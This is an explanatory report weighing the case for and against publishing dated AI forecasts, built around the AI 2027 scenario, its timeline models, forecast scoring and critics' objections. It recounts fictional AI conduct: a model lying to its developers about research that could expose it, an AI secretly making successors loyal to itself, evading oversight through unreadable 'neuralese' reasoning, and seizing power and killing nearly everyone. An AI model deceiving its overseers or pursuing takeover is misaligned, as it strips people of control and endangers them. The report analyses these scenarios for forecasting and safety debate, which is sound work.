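# Publishing dated AI forecasts: does it help or hurt AI safety work?

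## What a dated AI forecast is, and what AI 2027 predicted

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability or impact. Some people who work on AI risk publish their timelines with years and probabilities so that others can later compare them with events. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario in which AI advances from unreliable assistants in mid-2025 to machines that far outdo people at every cognitive task by the end of 2027.

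People in the field disagree about whether publishing dated forecasts does any good. Defenders say that dated predictions make forecasters accountable and help the field learn where it was wrong. Critics answer that such forecasts draw effort away from building safeguards, reduce trust in the field when a date passes, or encourage companies and governments to race. A third camp would keep forecasting but publish ranges of years, or tie safeguards to measured AI abilities, so that plans don't depend on a particular date.

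In this report, "AI safety work" includes technical research into making AI systems do what their developers intend and into noticing when they don't. It also includes companies' internal safeguards, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft, and policy work on laws, standards and international agreements. A forecast may help one of these and hurt another. For example, a date that gets a legislator's attention could also lead a researcher to drop a project that needs six years.

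### Four kinds of dated statement

A probability distribution divides 100% among all the years in which something might happen, with some share left for "much later" or "never". A headline year reduces that to one number. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord quotes the remark in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, along with a version from a month later in which Amodei added that the date was almost certainly no later than 2030. The later version is closer to a distribution because it gives both a likely date and an outer limit.

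A dated scenario is a step-by-step story that assigns months or years to its events. Its author has to pick one path, even where several looked about equally likely. A company's target date is different because it states an intention. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that his company is aiming at superintelligence, and that statement would be a target date if it included a year. A company can meet a target by spending more money or by quietly loosening the criteria, but a forecaster can't do either to make a forecast come true. When the head of an AI company names a year, listeners can easily mistake a forecast for a target, or a target for a forecast.

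A forecast's milestone matters as much as its year. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but forecasters define it differently. Ord's example of a long timeline comes from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose middle estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045. That is almost twenty years later than Amodei's 2026 or 2027, but some of the gap may come from the different definitions.

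### One distribution, three summaries

Ord works through a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027. The forecast, which Ord reported in 2026, is a probability distribution over when AI might become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year, was 2028, though he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, was 2030. His 80% interval ran from 2027, when the cumulative chance reached 10%, to some point after 2050, when it reached 90%. The mode is earlier than the median because the event cannot happen in the past but might take decades, so the probability rises steeply to a peak and then falls slowly.

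Kokotajlo's most likely year is therefore 2028, and his median is 2030. Ord imagines a policy maker who hears the whole distribution explained and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, because it could be anywhere from next year to six presidential terms away, with a one-in-five chance that even this range is wrong. Ord thinks this is a pretty good summary, and much better than "4 years", which most people would take to mean between three and five.

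He also grants that it understates how informative the distribution is. The distribution put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. Someone with no idea would have no grounds for putting more than a quarter of the probability on the next three years. Those four percentages are more useful than any of the three summaries to anyone drafting a law or planning a doctorate.

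The estimates have since risen. On November 10, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI of roughly this description will arrive before 2028. The distribution in Ord's essay implied a chance between 10% and 27%.

### How the authors built the scenario

*AI 2027* was the first major release of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. Kokotajlo, the nonprofit's director, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI and in 2021 had published a similar, shorter story about the years to 2026. He worked on *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, who handled computing power and security. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

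Work on AI 2027 began in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. More than 100 people gave feedback. The authors also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing sessions where participants act out the decisions of companies and governments. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, 8 to 14 people play for four hours, starting from the scenario's situation in April 2027. The project chose that month, which comes before most of the drama in the scenario, because it was the last point that felt to its members "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

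Lifland explained the choice of events in a 2026 episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research (episode 50). He and his coauthors tried to write down what they thought most likely on the main points, such as the timing and whether the AI turns against its makers. To tell a detailed story, they also had to include guesses they knew were improbable. For example, they gave the story's AI one specific set of goals, and Lifland recalled giving that set a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

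Choosing the most likely event every month would also have been a mistake, because it makes a story too calm. Suppose some drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. The best guess for each month is that it won't happen, but the chance of it happening at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is about 63%. Lifland thought AI 2027 included, if anything, too few shocks.

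### The story

AI 2027 centers on OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2025 OpenBrain sells AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, which impress people in demonstrations but are unreliable in practice. It then concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI help, and by January 2027 three times as fast. In February 2027 China steals the company's best model.

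In March 2027, OpenBrain develops what AI 2027 calls a superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. This speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because experiments still take time and computing power. Even so, AI researchers better than any human follow within months, and superintelligence arrives by December.

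Meanwhile the systems acquire goals of their own. OpenBrain's staff find that their AI has been lying about research that could have exposed it, and the news leaks. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to continue with China close behind, and the scenario has a different ending for each choice. In the race ending, the committee continues. The AI designs successors loyal to itself, gains control of government and industry through people who find it useful, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the United States pools its computing power, brings in outside researchers and switches to models whose written reasoning people can follow. The resulting superintelligence obeys a small committee, which uses its power in a way that is "largely good for the world", according to the AI Futures Project's summary.

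The authors wrote the second ending partly to avoid seeming surer of catastrophe than they were, and partly to see what success would take. The published version requires some luck. Lifland said on AXRP that they had tried for a while to write a good ending that still worked if slowing down for two or three months was not enough, but had trouble making the international politics believable.

### The models behind the story

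The scenario comes with five research supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander complained that many readers had missed the supplements, and argued that they turn a cool story into a contribution to the debate.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the timelines supplement, covers the first big step, a superhuman coder. A company with this AI could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers. Each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. One of the supplement's two models extends a trend in time horizons, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In March 2025 the time horizon was 15 minutes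 at 80% success, and the supplement assumed that it doubled every 4.5 months.

A simplified version of the calculation shows where 2027 comes from. Nikola Jurkovic's middle estimate was that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of a month and a half of working time, about 250 hours. Getting there from 15 minutes takes ten doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, they would take 45 months and end in December 2028. But the authors gave substantial weight to an accelerating trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, because they reasoned that a system able to manage a one-month task needs few new skills for a two-month one. On that trend, the ten doublings take about 29 months and end in August 2027.

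In the accelerating version, the doublings take no more than 45 months in total, however many there are, so the horizon becomes infinite by December 2028 and passes any task length the milestone might require. Lifland gave this version a 45% probability, the steady trend 45% and a slowing trend 10%. The full model also allows for AI speeding up its own development and for the time needed to make the coder cheap and fast. Still, much of the case for 2027 depended on the shape of a curve that no one could determine from the data of early 2025, and the authors later added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

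For each remaining step, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long human researchers would take without AI, and then how much AI would shorten that time. It expresses the speed-up as a progress multiplier, so at a multiplier of 5, one week of research with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without. It estimates that human researchers alone would need 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best researcher to one that is vastly better. A multiplier of 25 would cut that to about nine months, but the forecast has the multiplier rising towards 250 along the way, so its median dates for the two AIs are only four months apart.

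| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Median date if the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 (80% interval) | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 |

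The interval in the last row spans more than seventy years, and the story reaches superintelligence four months before the authors' median. The story's dates did not come from these models. According to Lifland, the estimates of computing power came early and were used directly in the scenario, while the timelines and takeoff work came late and mainly explained the authors' reasoning.

### The title year and the authors' medians

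At publication, the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the April 2025 medians for AGI as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. For the superhuman coder alone, the supplement gave 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for a panel of three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. Lifland's corrections in May 2025 made the medians of both his models later by two years.

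The title AI 2027 reflects Kokotajlo's median forecast when drafting began. His median slipped to 2028 shortly before publication, but Lifland said that moving the whole plot back by a year or two would have been a lot of work, and the team still regarded 2027 as about the most likely single year. In November 2025, after readers and newspapers had taken the title for a confident prediction, the team added a note on the mode and the medians to the foreword. It has admitted that it did not report the old medians very prominently.

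These figures must be compared with newer ones carefully because the group has changed its milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines its coding milestone, the automated coder, as the point at which a leading company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. That definition doesn't require 30 times the speed. The November 2026 update similarly defines the superhuman AI researcher milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of the update's authors expect this milestone in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

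### What an outsider can check

A falsifiable forecast is one worded so that a later observer can say whether it came true. The chapter of the scenario on mid-2025 has claims of both sorts. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that AI agents would be impressive in theory and unreliable in practice. Most people would probably agree that this happened, but it's hard to say what would have counted against it. In a note to the same chapter they forecast that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software. That gives a measure, a threshold and a date. When Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked it, the best score by the deadline was 74.5%, up from 72% when they made the forecast. The prediction was wrong, and anyone can see by how much. (Across all the numerical measures, they put progress in 2025 at roughly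 65% of the predicted pace.)

Many claims fall in between. "Superhuman coder, March 2027" has a number and a date, but the event would take place inside a company, where outsiders can't count the agents or time them against the best engineer. No one can grade claims about OpenBrain without first choosing a real company to stand in for it.

A single outcome can't show whether a probabilistic forecast was wrong. If a forecaster gave top-expert AI a 27% chance of appearing by the end of 2028, the forecast would not be wrong whether or not it appeared by then. Judging such forecasts requires many of them and a scoring rule, a formula that grades each stated probability once the outcome is known. A scenario usually gives no probabilities for its individual events, so a missed event shows that reality has diverged from the scenario, but not how surprising the miss should be.

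## The case for publishing dates: predictions that can be checked

People who publish dated forecasts defend them mainly as a remedy for vagueness. In the foreword to AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", so they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. They wrote that by "sticking our necks out with concrete predictions" and encouraging others to publish their disagreements, "we make it possible to evaluate years later who was right".

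*AI 2027* describes its task as in one sense impossible, like predicting how a third world war would go in 2027, but still worth attempting, just as the US military games out a conflict over Taiwan. Eli Lifland told Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that many people talked about an AI takeover without working out what one would look like. A concrete story gives other people something to dispute or build on.

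Defenders of dated forecasts claim four benefits. Forecasters find gaps in their own thinking, and critics can say exactly where they disagree. Scoring the forecasts later shows whose view of AI was more accurate. Anyone who writes a policy into a scenario can also see where it would fail.

### What authors learn from being specific

Daniel Kokotajlo made the first of these claims in August 2021, when he published *What 2026 looks like*, a dated scenario for 2022 to 2026. He wrote it one year at a time, much as his team later wrote AI 2027. He argued that most authors start with an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events run forwards and aren't arranged to prove a point. Asking what would really happen at each step made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". In several places he kept an event he found implausible because he couldn't think of a more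 plausible one.

Kokotajlo said in an interview (Collier, 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*) that the exercise can move an author's beliefs in either direction. An author may find that each step towards a possibility they had dismissed as crazy makes sense, or that a favourite theory has plot holes they can't fix.

His example is a passage on what chatbots would come to believe about themselves. By that point in the story, many people were asking chatbots whether they had feelings, so he had to decide what companies would train them to answer, a question he wouldn't otherwise have thought of. He guessed that companies would start with flat denials and that competition would then push companies towards more interesting answers. He now considers this only partly right and says he put too much weight on market forces.

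Most of the evidence for this benefit is the authors' own testimony. It is believable, since they describe being surprised by their own drafts, but it doesn't show that their beliefs became more accurate.

### Letting critics say exactly where they disagree

Kokotajlo also told Collier that people often talk past each other with abstractions such as "fast versus slow takeoff". If each side wrote down a story, they could see which events they disagreed about. In a reply to their critics, Kokotajlo and colleagues collected several examples from the weeks after AI 2027 came out.

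Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, estimated that new American tariffs could raise the cost of a leading AI data centre by 15–17% or more. The authors accepted the figure but answered that the computing power behind the largest AI was growing about fourfold a year, so tariffs might delay AGI by a few months at most. A rough calculation supports them. If a 16% rise in costs reduces computing power proportionally, growth at that rate makes up the loss in under six weeks. A case that tariffs matter would have to rest on a larger effect, such as a recession.

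The software entrepreneur Steve Newman objected to the speed of the later stages. He called the scenario a bet against Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If 1% of AI research had to proceed at the human pace, even infinitely fast AI could make the whole process only 100 times faster. The scenario's progress multiplier of 250 for its superintelligent AI researcher requires that share to be no more than 0.4%.

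Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that an AI better than the best human researchers can, by definition, do every task that they do. He thought the only serious bottleneck left was computing power for experiments, so the question was how far better judgement in choosing experiments could make up for running few of them. He guessed that the best employee of an AI company uses computing power about ten times as well as the median one, and that AI could go far beyond the best. The exchange narrowed a general doubt about the scenario to something researchers could measure, which is how fast AI's judgement about experiments improves. Lifland told Filan that researchers had published essentially nothing on this and that he would like people to measure it.

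Publishing a model also lets outsiders find mistakes that they couldn't find in a bare statement that AGI might come soon. A commenter named Peter Johnson noticed that the accelerating trend in the timelines model was so strong that almost any starting point, even "a sloth with an abacus", led to AGI within a few years. The forecasters answered that the trend was quick and dirty and that they never meant it for arbitrary starting points, but they agreed to state more clearly how heavily it influenced their conclusions. Lifland later credited Johnson with leading him to problems in the model.

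### How to score a forecast

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known scoring rule in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

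Suppose Ana gives an 80% chance that an AI will pass a certain test by the end of the year, and Ben gives 40%. The AI doesn't pass. Ana's score is 0.8² = 0.64, and Ben's is 0.4² = 0.16, so Ben did better on this question.

The Brier rule is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. Ben believes the chance is 40%. If he reports a probability *r*, his expected score is 0.4(1 − *r*)² + 0.6*r*², which simplifies to 0.24 + (*r* − 0.4)². The second term penalizes misreporting and is zero only when *r* is 0.4. If Ben says 80% to sound an alarm, or 0% to look hard-headed, his expected score worsens from 0.24 to 0.40.

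Some scoring rules lack this property. If the score were the plain difference without the square, Ben would expect 0.48 from an honest report and 0.40 from saying 0%, so the rule would reward him for exaggerating. AI forecasters have many other reasons to shade their numbers, such as to warn people in time or to avoid looking foolish. A proper rule removes only the incentive to exaggerate for a better score, which helps only if forecasters care about their scores.

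Ben's win on one question is weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. If the true chance was 80%, Ana's forecast was exactly right, but she would still lose to Ben one time in five. An observer who had trusted them equally should now favour Ben by three to one, because he gave a 60% chance to what happened and she gave it 20%. Two later results in Ana's favour, with the same forecasts, would more than cancel that. If they made the same forecasts on 20 independent questions, each with a true chance of 80%, Ana would finish ahead about 97% of the time.

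Forecasts about AI milestones may not be independent of each other. If AI soon speeds up AI research a great deal, most later milestones will arrive early, and if it doesn't, most will arrive late. Twenty forecasts about such milestones may therefore contain little more information than two or three independent ones.

### Evidence from political forecasting

The main evidence that scoring predictions can help comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. From the mid-1980s to 2003, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and he reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Questions typically had three possible answers, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

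On average, the experts were barely more accurate than if they had given each answer equal probability, and they were less accurate than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Experts who explained everything through one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

Tetlock also asked some experts in advance how much a given outcome would change their minds, then checked whether it did. Those whose predictions failed changed their minds much less than they had said they would. Many explained that they had almost been right, or that the event was still coming and they had only been wrong about the timing. This supports writing forecasts down, because without a record nobody could have shown how far the experts had departed from their own standards. It is also a warning for AI forecasters, who can always make the same excuse about timing.

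Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later led the Good Judgment Project, one of five research teams in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions on world events, and the organisers graded their forecasts with Brier scores. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Welton Chang and colleagues reported that less than an hour of training improved volunteers' scores by 6–11% compared with a randomly chosen untrained group. The project also put its top 2% of forecasters into special teams, and most of them stayed near the top in later years, which luck alone would not explain.

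In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to four groups for a ten-month tournament. One group was accountable for its results, one for the quality of its reasoning, one for both, and a control group for neither. The accountable forecasters were more accurate than the control group. Accountability for results improved accuracy more than accountability for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. This is probably the most encouraging experiment for someone who wants AI forecasters to publish numbers and be judged by the outcome.

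In a 1999 review of earlier experiments, however, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability improves thinking mainly when people know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves to well-informed listeners whose opinions they don't know. When people know their listeners' opinions, they tend to drift towards them, and once they have taken a public position, they tend to defend it. AI forecasters expect questions from well-informed critics, but they also know what many of their readers believe, and a famous forecast is a very public commitment.

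Forecasting was also easier in the tournaments than it is for AI. Most tournament questions closed within a year, and forecasters answered many of them and learned their scores quickly. In Tetlock's earlier study, experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. When AI will surpass people is a single question that may take decades to settle, and nobody has practised on earlier cases.

Imagining a future in detail can also make people overestimate its probability. In experiments that Tetlock described in the 2005 book, experts imagined various futures for Canada and Japan in detail and then gave higher probabilities to so many of them that the total came to well over 100%. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges in a footnote that writing a scenario may lead its author to believe in it too much, because people rate events as more likely when they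 can easily imagine them.

### What Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast got right and wrong

Kokotajlo's own record is the evidence that AI forecasters cite most often. He wrote *What 2026 looks like* more than a year before ChatGPT. In it, developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a single model in 2023 and earn enough to recover such costs within a year or so. By 2025 they focus less on making models bigger and more on having them work longer before they answer. The age of the AI assistant begins in 2026. Kokotajlo also predicted that the United States and China would use export controls to fight over chips.

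*Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025) contains grades for 35 predictions from the first three years.

| Year of the prediction | Fully correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The grader found 19 of the 35 predictions fully correct and called the results impressive, especially for a story that Kokotajlo had offered as just one way things might go. The share that were fully correct fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect for predictions further ahead. The technical predictions were more accurate than those about society, and Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated AI's abilities.

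These grades are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after hearing from Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Some predictions were vague, such as "the hype is building", and honest readers can give the same prediction opposite grades if the author didn't say what would count as correct. The grader listed Kokotajlo's claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among his best predictions, but Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger ones. The grader listed Kokotajlo's prediction that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 among the worst, but one commenter thought it was exactly right.

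Kokotajlo's clearest mistake concerned propaganda. He expected AI-written persuasion and censorship to split the internet into separate territories by 2026, including one for conservative Christians with its own email and payment systems. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this", though he remains unsure how much hidden influence AI has. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024, and they didn't. He expected AI to learn to act independently by playing games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and to reach expert level in 2025. An AI called Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, and companies later trained their agents mainly on mathematics, programming and web research.

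This record gave AI 2027 much of its authority. Kokotajlo and colleagues cited the essay in their foreword, conceding that it got many things wrong but calling it surprisingly successful. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* opened with the essay and the line "He got it all right", then listed exceptions. Collier found parts of AI 2027 implausible, but told Kokotajlo that the older essay's accuracy made her nervous about dismissing the new forecast.

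She asked him how much the record should count, and he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either". The 2021 essay covered the progression from text-predicting programs to chatbots and then agents. AI 2027 covers fewer years but more technical change, including new designs for AI systems and an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Getting the earlier progression right suggests good judgement about what developers will try next, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI research can run hundreds of times faster than it does now.

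The essay is also famous partly because it succeeded. Few people would remember it if it had failed, so readers should be careful about treating it as typical of dated scenarios. Kokotajlo anticipated a different complaint. He expected reality to diverge quickly from his story, and challenged anyone who later criticized him for this to produce a story they had written in 2021 that was just as detailed and more accurate. That is a fair way to compare him with his critics, but it doesn't show how much anyone should rely on the best story available.

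### Bets and prizes

The AI Futures Project offered money to draw out predictions that rivalled those in AI 2027. It said it would pay $100 for each error a reader found, at least $250 for an argument that would have led the team to write a substantially different scenario, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The team also invited sceptics to bet against them.

Within weeks, Kokotajlo and colleagues had confirmed two bets. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no AI would reach their superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Even odds favour Kokotajlo's side only if the chance of reaching the milestone by then is above 50%. That fitted Kokotajlo's forecast better than that of Lifland, whose median was 2030. The bet has a named judge, which partly solves the problem that outsiders can't see inside AI companies.

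Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. He will pay $800 in April 2028 if he is wrong and receive $100 if he is right. At those odds, the AI 2027 team should want the bet if they see more than an 11% chance that the scenario will prove at least as accurate as the essay. The team member who announced the bet protested that they were "basically giving money away to Jan". The bet thus revealed a disagreement within the team, and the protest suggests that at least one member didn't expect AI 2027 to match the essay's record, which had helped make the scenario credible.

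Most of the other offers depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, and the authors didn't want to bet on the same question repeatedly. They asked instead for conditional bets on what would happen if one occurred. This is the independence problem again, since ten bets on one underlying question are hardly more informative than one.

The prizes had disappointing results. One early entry described a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protests that delayed the intelligence explosion until the next decade. The authors agreed that this could happen. But Lifland told Filan that the alternative scenarios as a whole "weren't as exciting as we'd hoped", and that few people had built on AI 2027 in depth. The size of the prizes may have been part of the problem. AI 2027 took a small team more than a year, so $2,500 would cover little of the work needed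 to produce something comparable.

### Testing a policy by writing it into a story

The AI Futures Project uses the term "scenario scrutiny" for a test of policy proposals. Someone proposing a policy tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether each government or company is acting in its own interest. The project believes many proposals fail this test.

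One of its examples is legal liability, which would make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause. Suppose OpenBrain faces the central decision in AI 2027, whether to continue with an AI that may not share its goals or shut it down and give up its lead over a Chinese competitor two months behind. A liability law might have prevented some risky product releases years earlier, but it would do little to resolve this choice.

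Supporters of liability can answer that they are worried about something else, such as criminals misusing AI while courts still work normally. The project accepts that as a good reply. The two sides would then argue about which future is more likely, which is more useful than arguing about liability in general. The project also accepts that a policy may solve only part of the problem, and that a plausible success story doesn't prove a policy is good.

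In July 2026 the group applied the test to itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario about Plan A, its recommended policy. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, AI companies publish their research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project explained in its launch announcement that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement. The group recommends adopting the plan and predicts the effects that would follow. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the authors give a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it will happen.

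The AI Futures Project changed its plan while writing the story. It wanted the two countries to pause before either had a superhuman coder, but then realised that neither could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. It added an emergency programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and reports that this also changed its current policy priorities.

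The same reasoning set a limit on how long the slowdown could last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and assumes that China secretly uses the other 1.5% to develop dangerous AI. It calculates that such a project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Negotiators therefore need a plan for achieving what they want within that time.

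The test has a large gap, however. Astral Codex Ten explains that the authors decided America would make wise choices, while other countries have to behave believably. Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that, to make the deal attractive to China, the plan gives Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would be least likely to accept. The authors are open about the assumption, but it exempts the most important government from their own rule about incentives.

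Still, the detail gives critics something specific to improve. One commenter on the launch announcement, who had worked on the project, wrote that it wasn't the best plan he had seen, but that no other had been described in such detail. He preferred a version that relies mainly on limiting the supply of computing power, which he thought might by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

### Which of these benefits need a date

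Much of this would still hold without calendar years. Newman and Greenblatt could have had the same argument about a story that began in "year one", because they disagreed about how fast AI research can go once AI does it. Liability would help OpenBrain just as little if the story were set in 2035. Finding gaps usually requires the right order of events and realistic durations, such as how long it takes to build inspection equipment before a treaty can rely on it.

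Calendar years matter when a plan has to fit events outside the scenario. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the inspection technology will take one to two years to prepare. For the agreement to take effect in 2029, that work has to start by 2027 or 2028. The year also determines which president negotiates. But *AI 2040* uses a timeline because a concrete scenario needs one, and it acknowledges uncertainty about how much time remains. Even the 2040 date is flexible. Astral Codex Ten describes the timing of the final step to superintelligence as a matter of narrative flow, and would wait until 2100 if safety required it.

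Scoring is the benefit that requires dates, but the forecasts don't have to be about when AGI will arrive. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) makes ten forecasts for a single year, two in each of five areas, including mathematics and game design. In each area, the author named one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by December and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Readers can grade all ten within a year, and they know beforehand how surprising each result would be.

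AI 2027 has some predictions of this kind. One is that only 4% of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. Kokotajlo and colleagues stood by the figure when critics called it too low, pointing out that climate change had recently reached just 1%. Anyone will be able to look up the result, whatever has happened inside the AI companies.

The accountability argument is therefore much stronger for many short-range forecasts with probabilities than for one headline year. But short-range success may not carry over to the claims that matter most. A forecaster could predict every test score for 2026 correctly and still be wrong about whether automated programming leads to superintelligence within a year. To link the two, forecasters would have to state in advance which near-term results would change their minds about the later steps, and by how much. Tetlock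 asked his experts to do this and found that they didn't change their minds as they had said they would.

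## The case against: a dated scenario can pull effort away from building safeguards

Safety researchers have limited time, and a vivid forecast can influence how they spend it. Critics of dated scenarios worry that if a scenario is wrong, safeguards built around its dates and details may go to waste. They also worry that if powerful AI arrives in the predicted year for a different reason, people may still trust the forecaster's explanation and prepare the wrong defences.

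This argument leaves out the case where the forecaster is right about the date and the causes. Safeguards built for the scenario would then be the ones the field needed. How worrying the argument is depends on how likely that case is and how closely people fit their work to the scenario.

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, shows how one detail can affect the choice of defences. In the scenario, OpenBrain plans in April 2027 to keep its newest model in-house, so its safety team worries less about outsiders misusing the model and more about whether it has developed goals of its own. That makes sense for a model that no outsider can use, but it would be a poor choice if companies sold equally capable models.

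*Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, praises the scenario for concentrating on AI that improves AI. But MIRI's Max Harms doubts other parts of it. According to a reply by Kokotajlo and colleagues, he expects several companies to race each other and to release models as capable as those that OpenBrain, the scenario's leading company, keeps to itself. Even if this happened in the same year as in the scenario, safeguards would have to work at several companies at once and stop criminals who can buy access to the models.

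### Gyges on the steps in AI 2027

In August 2025 the writer SE Gyges published *AGI: Probably Not 2027*, which critiques the scenario chapter by chapter. Gyges's main objection is that the scenario requires many separate developments to happen as the authors expect. If one happens differently, later or less impressively, everything after it becomes much less likely. Gyges concluded that if the timeline turned out right, it would be "mostly by luck".

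In the scenario, OpenBrain develops its superhuman coder in March 2027. By then the company's AI must be able to work for long periods without close supervision, which Gyges considered an unsolved problem. OpenBrain also makes two breakthroughs. One is "neuralese", in which a model passes long lists of numbers back to itself instead of writing out its reasoning in words. The other is a better way to train each new model to produce quickly what the previous one needed a lot of computation to produce. Researchers had already tried versions of both, and Gyges saw no good reason to expect them to work spectacularly well this time, since nobody can tell when a line of research will pay off.

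Gyges also thought AI 2027 placed the danger mainly in training runs. Late in the story, an AI called Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research, secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Gyges asked why Agent-4 doesn't also earn money, bribe executives, arrange a change of leadership or offer itself to another company. Gyges thought the scenario also gave too little attention to the collapse of office employment, which the fictional Congress answers with a few relief payments, and to the danger that a company's leaders might use AI to seize power.

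This charge is only partly fair. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe Chinese spies stealing a model in under two hours, an AI that could hack into servers and copy itself, and testers who find that a model could help amateurs make biological weapons. They also mention executives who fantasize about taking over the world. But Agent-4's patience puzzled other readers too. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked why it doesn't fight back when OpenBrain locks its shared memory. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and answered that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but much weaker at corporate politics, and that trying to escape would be very risky for it. A safety team that relied on this part of the story would be badly prepared for an AI that was better at corporate politics than at AI research.

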